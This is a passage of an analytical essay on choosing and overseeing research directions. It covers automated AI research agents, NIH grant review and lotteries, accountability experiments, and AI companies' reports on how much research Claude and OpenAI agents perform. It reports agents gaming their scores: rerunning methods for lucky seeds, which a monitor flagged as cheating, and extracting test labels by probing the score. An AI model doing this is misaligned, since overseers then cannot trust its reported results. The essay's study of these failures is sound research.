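The choice of direction can matter more when agents cannot leave it. In some runs on sycophancy, Chen and colleagues restricted the kinds of method agents could use. With a free choice, agents closed 26.4 per cent of the gap. When they could only train the model to imitate example answers, they closed 4.5 per cent using data they constructed and 6.0 per cent using public data. Allowing one more training objective, which kept the model close to a reference version of itself, raised the result on constructed data from 4.5 to 18.7 per cent. These were also single runs, but the differences are large. An overseer who allowed only imitation would have lost most of the improvement, however many methods the agents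 tried within that limit.

### Changing direction during a run

In a later comparison, Cai and colleagues mapped agents' submitted programs by similarity of approach. An agent usually stayed in one region of the map for its whole run, even when other agents had found better solutions elsewhere.

To address this, they split the run at fixed times. Four agents begin separately, each with about 6 per cent of the computing budget, and the one with the highest score continues alone. After one-third and two-thirds of the budget has been used, four new agents receive copies of the current agent's files but not its conversation history, and the best of them takes over. This resembles restarting from the same state, except that the agents are meant to diverge.

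On 13 research and engineering tasks with automatic scores, the method averaged 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1. One continuous run averaged 0.47, and the best of four separate runs, each with a quarter of the budget, averaged 0.54. Splitting the budget and clearing the history each helped, but doing both helped most. The agent's record of its earlier reasoning seems to help keep it on one approach.

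Telling an agent to change direction had no detectable effect on its chance of getting the best score in its round. In each later round, two of the four new agents were told to choose a fundamentally different approach. One of these two had the best score in 81 of 178 rounds (46 per cent), compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. This suggests that running several continuations and comparing them is more useful to an overseer than ordering a new approach, at least when scoring takes few resources.

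Advice about direction can change what agents investigate without changing their best score. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*, ran the same automated research system twice on a simulated four-legged robot that had to avoid obstacles. The agents chose directions for themselves in one version and consulted a model of a particular researcher's preferences before each choice in the other.

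In five of their 45 experiments, the advised agents tried adjusting the robot's behaviour after training. The unadvised agents never tried this in 34 experiments, and they separately diagnosed the same flaw in the training data in seven of their eleven lines of work before acting on it in one. The unadvised version still produced the best trained robot, with a weighted success rate of 90.96 compared with 88.48 for the advised version. The advised version got the highest score overall, 92.43, by adding a filter to a robot it had already trained, but the team chose the filter's setting using the same tests that produced the score. A different researcher ran each version, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the advice from that of the researcher.

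Small changes in wording may also have large effects. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) reports 13 development runs in which changes to the one or two sentences naming the research area coincided with large shifts in the questions agents chose. An overseer who writes those sentences may influence the choice of question more than they realise.

### The best of about 150 scores

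Running many methods and keeping the one with the highest score biases that score upward. Suppose each measured score is a method's true quality plus random noise with standard deviation σ. If 150 methods are all equally good, the highest score will be about 2.6σ above their true quality on average. Chen and colleagues had roughly 150 scored methods in a typical run, and they acknowledge that the best score is too high for this reason.

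When methods do differ, part of the winner's lead is real. Suppose true quality and noise both follow bell curves, with standard deviations of 4 and 3 points. Measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(4² + 3²) = 5, and the winner of 150 scores about 2.6 standard deviations, or 13 points, above the average. The real share of this lead is 4² / (4² + 3²), or 64 per cent, so the winner is about 8 points better than the average method and the other 5 points are luck.

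The same bias can distort comparisons between directions. The best of ten equally good methods will score about 1.5σ too high on average. If agents try 150 methods in one direction and ten in another, the first will look better by about 1.1σ even if the two are equally promising. An overseer should give each direction the same number of trials, or estimate the advantage by retesting the winners on new data.

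Chen and colleagues tested some methods again, using automated conversations that tried to provoke the unwanted behaviour and rated it from 1 to 10, with lower scores being safer. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a mid-ranked method 5.4, and the winner 5.7. On prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes, the scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. The mid-ranked methods achieved nearly all of the improvement. This could be due to luck in selecting the winner or to diminishing returns, and four methods per behaviour are too few to tell which.

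Agents can add to the bias deliberately. In August, a monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating, and 26 of those involved rerunning the same method in the hope of a lucky score. The April agents could submit results without limit. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many random seeds (the starting values for random choices), kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next generation. Some agents also worked out the correct labels of individual test examples by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. Wen and colleagues found that limiting submissions prevented such tricks only when the limit was very strict, around ten submissions over hundreds of hours.

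Longer searches can widen the gap between the score and real improvement. In *Beneath the Diff*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents revise the code for four language-model tasks up to 500 times. The agents kept editing different lines, but the number of distinct kinds of change fell by 50 to 70 per cent. By the 300th revision, the score the agents were optimising had improved 2.0 to 2.6 times as much as results on separate tests.

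He and colleagues reduced the problem by favouring neglected kinds of change, rejecting near-repeats, and undoing recent work when a separate audit score fell too far behind. They also kept a third set of tests that no part of the system used. On those tests, the share of the measured gain that was real rose by 84 per cent. The third set matters because an overseer who repeatedly uses a "held-out" test to choose between directions is selecting on that test too.

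### Directions that start slowly

A comparison can also rank directions wrongly if it ends too early. Suppose direction A scores 60 after a day and never improves, while B scores 30 after a day and 90 after ten. An overseer who drops the weaker direction after the first day will keep A and never see B's later results. The system in *Fork-and-Flush* risked this error whenever it selected a branch after about 6 per cent of the budget. It did best on 12 of the 13 tasks, so early scores were apparently a useful guide there, but all the tasks gave frequent and reliable scores.

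Two week-long runs by Chen and colleagues on larger models show how much early scores can change. After two hours, the best score was 11.2 in the first run and 4.2 in the second, but the first run ended at 21.6 and the second at 38.7. Each score is relative to a different starting model, so the runs don't directly compare two research directions. The second run found its best method on the third day and the first run only on the last, which would make it hard to choose a stopping time in advance.

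Before adopting fixed times, Cai and colleagues tried waiting until progress stalled, but 15 of 25 runs used up their budgets before the system detected a stall. Each small improvement restarted the wait, so an agent could keep refining a mediocre approach without triggering a change.

Limits on the size of each experiment can exclude a direction before the comparison begins. In August, agents rarely tried reinforcement learning because each method had only about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor. In April, reinforcement learning mostly failed, as did methods that have a model learn from examples in its prompt. Wen and colleagues attribute these failures to the small models' limited abilities and think both approaches might work on more capable models.

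A low score may also reflect poor implementation, as in the experiments of Si, Yang and colleagues. Wen and colleagues give the example of an unstable training run. A search guided only by the score might abandon the whole direction, but an agent that reads the training record could correct the settings and try again. Process information is therefore useful even when outcomes are easy to measure.

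### Choosing what to measure

The winning direction depends on the measure, which somebody has to choose before the comparison starts. Choosing the measure is itself a strategy-level decision, and running more agents doesn't test whether it was a good one.

Chen and colleagues show how much the choice of benchmark can matter. They had one team reduce prompt injection using a single benchmark instead of several. The team's best method closed 70.9 per cent of the gap on that benchmark. On two others meant to measure the same failure, it widened the gap by 11.9 per cent on one and closed only 2.0 per cent on the other. They then gave three teams different benchmarks for jailbreaks. Each team improved on its own benchmark, but almost none of the improvement carried over to the others. The researchers recommend using as many benchmarks as possible, because they found it hard to predict which ones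 would produce methods that generalise.

Additional checks can also change which direction wins. In the week-long run that ended at 21.6, the highest-scoring method reached 48.0 but was rejected because the trained model refused too many harmless requests, a problem the researchers had anticipated and included a check for. Without that check, the comparison would have favoured a direction that made the model safer partly by making it less useful.

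In another experiment, the search accepted only methods that a language model judged surprising. On sycophancy, the best of these scored higher than the best method from an ordinary search but did worse in the test conversations, so an overseer would draw opposite conclusions about the value of novelty depending on which measure they used. On power seeking, the best surprising method matched the ordinary search's score and did much better in the conversations.

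*Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) scores automated researchers by how closely their choices match those of human researchers, not by payoff. This could help an overseer predict whether an agent will behave like a typical research team. But an agent would lose points for choosing a good direction that humans neglected, as also happens when forecasts are judged by what a field later pursued.

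Both Anthropic studies began with problems that already had a suitable score. The researchers also chose the models and the time allowed for each experiment. The agents then compared hundreds of methods within those limits, but neither study compared working on its chosen problem with using the same researchers and computing budget for something else.

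## Evidence from science funding and accountability experiments

Public funding agencies have chosen research directions for decades, and they keep records of what they turned down. At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest funder of biomedical research, committees of scientists score each application before anyone does the work. The NIH converts the scores into percentiles, with 0 the best, and generally funds applications in percentile order until the money runs out. Between 1980 and 2008 it awarded about 4,700 of its standard project grants (R01s) a year, so it has far more decisions to learn from than a single laboratory. But the results arrive years later, and the NIH never learns what most rejected applications would have produced with its money.

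### Proposals on either side of a funding line

Researchers can approximate the missing alternative by comparing applications that narrowly won a grant with ones that narrowly missed. Suppose an agency funds every application with a percentile of 15 or lower, where lower is better. Applications at 15 and 16 are probably about equally good, because one reviewer's mood could have reversed their order. If the applicants at 15 later publish more, the grant is the likely reason.

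Agencies make exceptions, so the line only changes the probability of a grant. The usual estimate allows for this:

effect of a grant = (average output just inside the line − average output just outside it) / (share funded just inside − share funded just outside).

If the agency funds 90 per cent of applicants just inside the cutoff and 20 per cent of those just outside, the funding rates differ by 0.7. If the first group also publishes 0.7 more papers on average, a grant adds 0.7 / 0.7 = 1 paper.

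Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity*, used the NIH's funding lines to estimate the effect of a grant, with data on all R01 applications from 1980 to 2000, successful or not. They estimated that a grant worth about $1.7 million led to one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 7 per cent, which implies that applicants would have published about 14 papers without it.

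Records of funded projects suggest a much larger effect. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) analysed a large sample of R01 grants and found that the median grant supported six publications. The samples and measures differ, so the two figures are only roughly comparable, but an overseer who credited the grant with all six papers would probably overestimate its effect several times over. Jacob and Lefgren's explanation is that researchers who miss an NIH grant often find another funder, so some of the rejected projects presumably went ahead anyway. Comparing funded and rejected applicants therefore measures what the grant added to a researcher's output, which may be much less than what the project was worth.

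Results for other funders vary. A Chilean programme increased the number of papers but not their quality. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* found no effect on the output of Russian medical researchers. It also cites a study of physicists in which grant winners gained about six papers relative to rejected applicants.

Cutoff studies apply only to proposals near the funding line. They suggest that swapping the last approved application for the first rejected one would make little difference on average, but they give no information about an application well below the line, such as one at the 60th percentile. If a committee consistently scores theory projects that low, these studies cannot show whether it is right.

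### Do review scores predict results?

Two economists tested the ranking itself in a 2015 *Science* study of 137,215 R01 grants that the NIH had funded between 1980 and 2008. They compared grants that the same committee had scored in the same year, and adjusted for each applicant's publications, earlier grants, experience and institution. Without these adjustments, a committee that simply favored famous scientists would seem good at judging proposals, because famous scientists tend to publish well-cited work.

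A peer-review score about 10 percentile points worse was associated with 15 per cent fewer citations, 7 per cent fewer publications, 19 per cent fewer highly cited papers and 14 per cent fewer patents. Lefgren said in Science News' *A peer-reviewed study finds value in peer-reviewed research* that the result suggested reviewers "do on average have a clue".

Fang and colleagues disagreed with the favourable reading of these data. In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, they reanalysed the 102,740 grants with a percentile of 20 or better, because the NIH now rarely funds anything worse. Scores accounted for only about 1 per cent of the variation in citations. In a random pairing of a grant from the more cited half with one from the less cited half, the more cited grant would have the better score about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per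 cent by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of 0, 17 per cent produced no citations.

The two analyses are compatible. Fang and colleagues' fitted line implies that a grant at the 20th percentile receives about 96 fewer citations than one at the 10th, which is a large difference given that the average grant in the *Science* study received 291. But the standard deviation was 574, so luck and other factors the scores don't capture matter far more in any one case. Following the scores would therefore benefit an agency that funds a thousand grants a good deal, but an overseer making a single choice very little. Fang and colleagues' figures imply a correlation of about 0.09 between scores and citations. In the earlier example of ten proposals worth 20 units on average, choosing by scores this weak would raise the expected value to about 21.3.

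The true correlation could be somewhat higher or lower. Looking only at the top fifth of scores lowers the measured correlation, just as a committee that sees only its approved projects will underrate its own foresight. But Fang and colleagues did not adjust citations for the year of the grant. They point out that papers now attract more citations than they once did and that funding lines have become stricter, which could produce some correlation even if reviewers had no foresight.

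Both analyses found that scores predicted citations best among the top-ranked grants. In the reanalysis, only grants with percentiles of 2 or better earned significantly more citations than those ranked below them. In the *Science* study, moving from the 10th percentile to nearly 0 added about 0.05 papers per grant in the most cited 0.1 per cent, roughly doubling the average, while moving from the 30th to the 20th added 0.0004. Reviewers can apparently recognise a few outstanding applications but have trouble ranking the other good ones.

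Neither analysis can show how many good projects the committees rejected. The economists left out unfunded applications because a grant itself affects what a researcher produces, so low output from a rejected applicant would not show that the reviewers were right. They thought it unlikely that the NIH systematically rejects promising work, because among the grants it funded, those with better scores had better results. That inference is reasonable for applications just below the funding cutoff, but it is an extrapolation for those far below it.

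About 1 per cent of the funded grants had percentiles worse than 50, and among these, worse scores were associated with more citations. NIH staff had made exceptions for these applications, presumably because they saw something the committee had missed. This is another instance of the selective labels problem, so we can infer little from these grants' success about the thousands of other applications with similar scores.

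### How reviewers treat novel proposals

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues studied reviewers without needing to know how the projects would turn out. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), they helped run a real competition at a US medical school for ideas about endocrine-related disease. It attracted 150 short proposals. Each of 142 researchers from the school scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10 for likely impact, without knowing who had written them or who else was reviewing them.

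A librarian tagged each proposal with terms from a standard medical index. The researchers measured a proposal's novelty as the share of all possible pairs of its terms that had never appeared together in a published article.

With other proposal characteristics held constant, the most novel proposal would score 2.67 points lower than the least novel. The penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth of proposals. Among the more conventional proposals, slightly more novelty raised scores.

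This result is less secure than its size suggests because nobody can assign novelty at random, so the estimate depends on adjusting for a proposal's topic, its author's record and its presentation. Without those adjustments, the penalty was only 0.25 points and could easily be due to chance. The adjusted estimate used 689 scores, but with about 14 reviewers per proposal, these cover only around 50 proposals. As Boudreau and colleagues acknowledge, the most novel ideas may also be worse on average, in which case the reviewers were right to mark them down.

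The evidence about expertise is stronger, because Boudreau and colleagues assigned reviewers at random. Reviewers whose own work was closest to a proposal scored it about one point lower than those whose work was furthest from it. The researchers think specialists notice more faults. If only the closest reviewers' scores had counted, the average proposal would have moved by about 32 places in the ranking of 150.

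This matters when an overseer compares different kinds of work. Suppose a committee has several experts on detectors and nobody who works on theory. It may mark down a detector project because it understands the work well, and a theory project because the work is unusual. The scores would then partly reflect who sits on the committee, and asking more people with the same backgrounds would not help.

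The way a committee combines its scores can also work against risky projects. In *Choose Your Moments*, Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) note that agencies typically use a simple average, and suggest this as one explanation for the common complaint that they fund too little radical research. For example, if three reviewers give the detector project 6, 6 and 6, and the theory project 2, 3 and 10, the detector wins by an average of 6 to 5. The average hides that one reviewer thinks the theory could be exceptional. That reviewer may be wrong, but the opinion may be the most important thing the committee knows about the project.

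### What tolerance of early failure does

Approving a risky project achieves little if the researchers expect to be penalised when it fails. Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, modelled how to pay someone who must choose between a familiar method and a new one of unknown value. The best scheme for encouraging the new method tolerates or even rewards early failure and pays for long-term success. It also requires job security, timely feedback, and an advance commitment to the payment plan.

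The earlier example of two research directions shows why. Staying with the reliable direction A for ten months yields 50 units. Trying the risky direction B for the first month, and returning to A if it fails, yields 56 on average.

Now suppose that the researcher receives a fixed share of the output but loses the job after a month without results. Trying B then produces 100 units one time in five and nothing otherwise, an average of 20, so the researcher will stay with A. The threat of dismissal has made B the worse choice for the researcher, although it is still better for the laboratory. A severance payment could restore the incentive to try B, but it would have to be worth as much to the researcher as 37.5 units of output.

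Alternatively, the laboratory could pay the researcher a share of the output from the last five months only, and guarantee the job until then. Staying with A counts for 25 units. Trying B counts for 50 if it works. If B fails, the researcher will have been back on A for months and the count is still 25, so the researcher risks nothing by trying B.

InformationWeek's *Pay-For-Performance Compensation Limits Innovation* describes a computer game that Manso and Florian Ederer used to test the idea. Players ran a lemonade stand for 20 rounds. They could fine-tune a previous manager's strategy, or move the stand and try a very different mix of products. One group received a fixed wage, another received half the profits from every round, and a third had a contract that tolerated early failure and rewarded later success.

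Players with this third contract explored more and were more likely to find a new and better strategy than players in the other two groups. A fixed wage also protects people when they fail, so apparently protection was not enough and players also needed to gain something from eventual success. The threat of early termination reduced exploration, and a severance payment partly restored it. The AEA RCT Registry, where economists register experiments in advance, lists a replication by a team led from Shanghai Jiao Tong University that was due to finish in April 2026.

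The lemonade stand game isolates the effect of incentives, but its profits arrive immediately and its players have no careers at stake. In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso looked for the same effect among working scientists. They compared investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) with NIH-funded scientists who had similarly impressive early careers. HHMI is a private funder that supports people rather than specific projects. It commits its money for several years, allows investigators to change direction, and withdraws support gradually if it decides not to renew.

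The HHMI investigators produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate and moved into new topics more often. They also published more papers that did badly, as expected if they were taking more risks. This comparison is closer to the overseer's situation than the game is, but the evidence for cause and effect is weaker. HHMI chose its investigators for their promise, and earlier publications are only a partial measure of that. It also gave them generous funding, so tolerance of failure may explain only part of the difference.

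Outcome bias makes it hard to keep tolerating failure. An overseer may sincerely promise not to hold a failed project against anyone, then decide after it fails that it was a bad idea from the start. Researchers who expect this will ignore the promise, which is one reason to write down the terms before the project begins. The promise also protects people who choose badly or work carelessly, along with those who took a sensible risk. In the example, tolerating failure is worthwhile only because the researcher drops B after a month, so a funder that tolerates early failure still needs to check whether the researchers have learned from it.

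### Holding people accountable for process or for outcomes

Most earlier psychology experiments favoured judging people by their reasoning rather than their results, because people who expected to be judged by results became anxious and clung to failing plans. But those experiments generally lasted one session and used tasks with known answers.

Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, ran a much longer test as part of a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Over ten months, 1,850 people estimated the probabilities of up to 137 events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a given date. After giving everyone the same 90 minutes of training, the researchers randomly assigned them to be held accountable for their accuracy, for the quality of their process, or equally for both.

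Half of the process score came from other forecasters, who rated how useful people's written explanations were and how well they applied the training. The other half came from habits that had correlated with accuracy in the tournament's first three years, such as updating forecasts often and linking to sources.

The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score. If a forecaster gives an event a probability p, the score is

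(1 − p)² + (0 − (1 − p))² if it happens, and (0 − p)² + (1 − (1 − p))² if it does not.

Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. A forecaster who gives 75 per cent to an event that happens scores 0.125.

When Chang and colleagues averaged the forecasts within each condition, people accountable for outcomes scored 0.277, those accountable for both scored 0.297, and those accountable for process scored 0.330. The gap between outcome and process accountability was wider on questions that opened later in the tournament. The gap was much smaller for individual forecasters, about 0.02, and was not significant on one of the two measures of accuracy.

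In a separate comparison, people with no accountability scored 0.411 and people accountable for outcomes scored 0.282, where lower is better. This suggests that either kind of accountability is much better than none, but the groups were not well matched and only the accountable group had received training.

The process score had a sound basis, because in every condition people who reported using the training guidelines more often also made better forecasts. Yet rewarding people for good process produced less accurate forecasts than rewarding them for accuracy. One explanation is that careful thinkers tend to follow the guidelines, but rewarding someone for following them doesn't make that person think more carefully. Chang and colleagues suggest that people accountable for process became too attached to standard practice and learned less from experience. All the participants eventually found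 out how the events they had forecast turned out, so the difference must come largely from what they had reason to learn.

Process accountability did improve communication. Explanations from the process group led 10.6 per cent of readers to change their forecasts, compared with 8.2 per cent for the outcome group. These changes improved accuracy about 85 per cent of the time, whichever group had written the explanation. A research overseer who judges proposals by their arguments should expect the arguments to become more convincing, but the projects may not improve.

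The researchers tested only one version of process accountability, and better guidelines might have closed the gap. Holding people accountable for both process and outcomes kept most of the advantage in accuracy and most of the advantage in persuasion (9.9 per cent), so it is an attractive compromise where results are available.

### Why forecasting suits outcome accountability better than research does

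Every question in the tournament had a definite answer, and most forecasters learned a few answers each month. Chang and colleagues say these conditions may have favoured learning from outcomes, and they leave open whether the result would hold with less feedback. A laboratory that makes ten major choices a year would need almost 14 years to make 137, and its members would often disagree about whether a project had succeeded.

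Forecasting also avoids the problem of missing alternatives, because the outcome can be observed whatever the forecaster predicts. A forecaster who is wrong about whether North Korea will test a missile finds out. A reviewer who is too pessimistic about a theory project prevents it from being funded, and then usually never learns of the mistake. If reviewers were held accountable only for the results of projects they had approved, they could protect their records by rejecting anything doubtful.

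A funder could try to make research more like the tournament by having reviewers forecast specific outcomes, for instance whether a project will reach a stated goal within three years. Suppose a theory project has a 20 per cent chance of success, and one reviewer correctly says 20 per cent while another says 5 per cent. If the project fails, their Brier scores are 0.08 and 0.005, and because lower scores are better, the worse forecaster looks better. If it succeeds, the scores are 1.28 and 1.805. The accurate reviewer's score is better by only 0.045 on average and is worse in four cases out of five. By the standard used in the earlier calculation on track records, it would take about 220 such projects to tell the two reviewers apart reliably.

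An agency the size of the NIH could easily collect 220 results after a three-year wait, but only from projects it had funded. To learn whether its reviewers are too pessimistic about the projects they reject, it would have to fund some of those too.

### Partial lotteries

A partial lottery is a practical way to do this. Reviewers remove seriously flawed proposals and may approve a few outstanding ones directly, then the funder draws lots among the rest. Fang and colleagues proposed that NIH reviewers identify the top 20 per cent of applications and that the agency award grants within that group at random or according to its priorities. They proposed this mainly to save reviewers' time, since scores distinguish poorly between good applications. They noted that New Zealand's Health Research Council already used a lottery for its Explorer Grants.

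Lotteries have since spread to other funders. The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots when its panels cannot choose between proposals near the funding line. In 2022 the British Academy began a trial that awards small research grants by lottery among all applications that pass a quality threshold. The Academy has reported awards to a wider range of applicants and institutions, but this does not show whether the projects turned out better or worse than those reviewers would have picked.

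A lottery can provide evidence of a grant's effect on research. Winners and losers in the draw differ only by chance, so the funder can compare their later work without assuming, as cutoff studies do, that applications just above and below a line are alike. The result also applies to everyone in the draw, not only to those near a cutoff. The paper on the Russian President's Grants found no randomised evidence on whether grants make researchers more productive. A lottery provides that evidence if the funder keeps track of the losers.

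The second kind of evidence shows how well reviewers predict which projects will succeed. Suppose a committee ranks 200 acceptable proposals, seals the ranking, and draws lots for 100 grants. About 50 grants will go to proposals in the lower half, which the committee would have rejected if it had funded by rank. Several years later, the funder can open the ranking and see whether the funded projects from the upper half did better. Because every proposal had a known chance of a grant, the funder can also use the inverse-probability estimator.

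One round would rarely be enough. If scores are as weakly related to results as Fang and colleagues found, the average difference between the two halves will be about 0.14 standard deviations. The funder would need roughly 800 completed grants from each half to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. A national agency could award that many in a year or two. A laboratory that chooses among three projects a few times a year never could, though it might detect a much larger mistake, such as a committee that consistently rejects its best proposals.

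To get this information, the funder gives up whatever it would have gained by following the scores. That loss seems small for most acceptable NIH applications. It may be considerable for the very best, since both analyses of NIH grants found that reviewers were most perceptive about those. It would therefore make sense to fund the very best directly and draw lots among the other acceptable applications.

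The funder doesn't learn how proposals that fail the first screening would have turned out, including any brilliant ones that looked absurd. It could give these a small chance of funding as well, say one in fifty, and weight the few results accordingly. That would be expensive if most of them really are bad, and the estimates would be noisy for years.

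## Observations inside AI laboratories: who chooses the next step and who checks

The NIH keeps records of the applications it rejects, so economists can study them. AI companies choose their research directions in private, and outsiders mostly know only what the companies publish. According to *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, companies also often use new models in their own research before releasing them. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published some figures on who decides what in this research.

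### A test of the next step

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a test of whether Claude would have made better choices than the company's own researchers. Anthropic took sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers used Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run programs, to investigate open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. In each session, Anthropic found a moment when the researcher chose a direction that led the session astray before it got back on track, for a total of 129 moments.

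Various Claude models read only the work up to that moment and proposed a next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the proposal or the researcher's actual choice was better. It preferred the proposal 51 per cent of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, and 64 per cent of the time for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. With 129 moments, each figure has a margin of error of eight or nine points, so Opus 4.5 may have had no advantage, while Mythos Preview clearly had one at these moments.

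Anthropic's comparison does not show that Mythos Preview chooses better than the researchers, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the human choice had room for improvement. It acknowledges that the comparison is not like-for-like. Such selection can have a large effect. Suppose a researcher and a model each independently propose a good step 70 per cent of the time and a poor one otherwise, and a judge picks the better step, or picks at random if both are good or both are poor. When the researcher's step is poor, the model wins the 70 per cent of cases in which its own step is good and half of the remaining 30 per cent. It therefore wins 85 per cent of the time, although it is no better than the researcher. When the researcher's step is good, the model wins only 35 per cent of the time.

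Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong. The judge preferred the models' suggestions in only about 20 per cent of these. Suppose that this figure applies to Mythos Preview and that research consists only of detours and moments when the researcher's next move is strong. If a quarter of the moments were detours, the judge would prefer the model's suggestions 31 per cent of the time overall. That share would reach half only if 68 per cent of the moments were detours. Taken at face value, the two results suggest that the researchers still chose better on the whole.

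The second set, a check on the judge, shows that it did not simply prefer whatever a Claude model had written. The check does not rule out outcome bias, which Baron and Hershey found in people. A judge that sided with the researcher whenever the session went well, and with the model whenever it went badly, would produce the same pattern. But outcome bias cannot easily explain the rise from 51 to 64 per cent, because the sessions ended the same way whichever model was making suggestions. The rise is therefore the most informative part of the result, unless newer models have only become better at writing suggestions the judge prefers.

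The judge knew that the researcher's step had led the session astray, but nobody ran the model's step. Checking the training data first, for example, might have revealed the fault in ten minutes or wasted an afternoon. The session did get back on track, so a suggestion that resembles the eventual solution was probably a good one. If the suggestion resembles neither the detour nor the solution, the judge has to imagine what would have happened. The 64 per cent is therefore the rate at which a judge preferred the model's steps, and the rate at which they would have worked could be higher or lower. In some cases, a laboratory could find out by restoring the files and running both steps, which seems feasible for a crashing program but not for a six-month project.

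Anthropic's chart of the results includes a line for the "practical ceiling", which Anthropic set by having a model read each session to the end and then write an "ideal" answer. A model choosing a step doesn't know how the session will end, so it may fall short of the line without having poor judgement. The line is also not a true upper limit, because the model that wrote the ideal answer knew only the path the session had taken and could easily have missed a better one that nobody tried.

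These choices were also much smaller than a choice between the detector, the test suite and the theory. Anthropic considers the test relevant because day-to-day research is largely a series of decisions about what to do next. But Lightman and colleagues found that a series of reasonable steps can make little progress. Anthropic acknowledges that people are still better at picking important problems, deciding which results to believe and recognising dead ends.

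### Who decides what

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a much larger study, shows how people and Claude divide decisions in ordinary use. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to Claude or the user. On average, users made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counted as done) and 20 per cent of the execution decisions (such as which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run).

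These were mostly programming sessions by the general public, so they are only indirect evidence about research laboratories. The study also left out sessions without a user present, which are a substantial share of activity and presumably leave more of the planning to Claude. The percentages also give every decision the same weight. If a session contains ten planning decisions and Claude makes three, one of those three may be the choice of approach that determines the rest of the work.

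It can also be hard to say who made a decision. A user who accepts Claude's suggested approach unchanged has arguably decided something, but Claude has made most of the decision. Claude took about 16 actions per user instruction in sessions where it made more than 80 per cent of the planning decisions, compared with about eight in sessions where the user made more than 80 per cent of the execution decisions. So people who hand over the planning also tend to check in less often.

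In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its own AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation that had divided such work into more than sixty tasks and rated how far current AI automates each. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, AI at level 3 "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. At level 5 no human is involved.

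Anthropic examined internal records, including Slack messages, and found that Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at level 3 or above, and no measured area had reached level 5. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an AI system at level 5 would identify the problem itself, solve it and deploy the solution.

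"Leads" therefore has a narrower meaning than in everyday speech. A person who leads a research group usually chooses what the group works on, but at level 4 a human can still choose the problem and write the prompt. People could have chosen the directions for all of the work in the 26 per cent. The index could rise much further without any change in who chooses directions. If choosing them accounted for 2 per cent of the work, people could make every such choice while Claude led the other 98 per cent.

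OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), also from September, states, "People still set our research priorities". According to the company, people also choose which ideas and findings to follow up, and whether to scale up, pause or release a system. The company reports that it now has an automated "research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Because the definition includes human direction, building such a system is not evidence that it can choose research directions well.

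OpenAI supports the statement by sorting what its coding agents write into Epoch AI's categories. The first category, high-level planning, covers deciding what to work on, what to continue and where to allocate resources. It made up a minimal fraction of the agents' output. But OpenAI measured output in tokens, and recommending the theory project takes far fewer tokens than writing the code for a detector. Planning would therefore be a small fraction even if agents were making many of the important choices.

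In the six months before the report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. They were evidently following this work closely enough to correct it, although the figure does not distinguish changes of direction from small technical fixes.

OpenAI also reports that in August it required researchers to run its new model, Astra, in more secure environments after preliminary evidence suggested that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. In the training work that OpenAI analysed, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent over the following week, and increased allocation to other models offset about 85 per cent of the decline. An overseer who restricts one direction should therefore expect the resources to go to another. In the example of the three projects, rejecting the theory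 without deciding what replaces it may in effect approve more work on detectors.

All these figures come from companies describing their own work, and a model made the classifications in both Anthropic's study of coding sessions and OpenAI's analysis of task success. Outside scrutiny has sometimes weakened such evidence. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, reviewed a report in which Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests, and recommended that Anthropic survey more staff and give them more finely graded answer options.

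Anthropic also plans to place evaluators from several outside organisations inside the company. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that their access to internal processes and data would be comparable to that of employees. They could then check how Anthropic classifies its work, and perhaps ask who proposed a given project.

### Two unpublished research questions

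In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when agents make more of the research decisions. They gave agents the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other asked how to detect when the data given to TabPFN, a model for tables, no longer resemble the data it was built on. The original researchers wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches, and later reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

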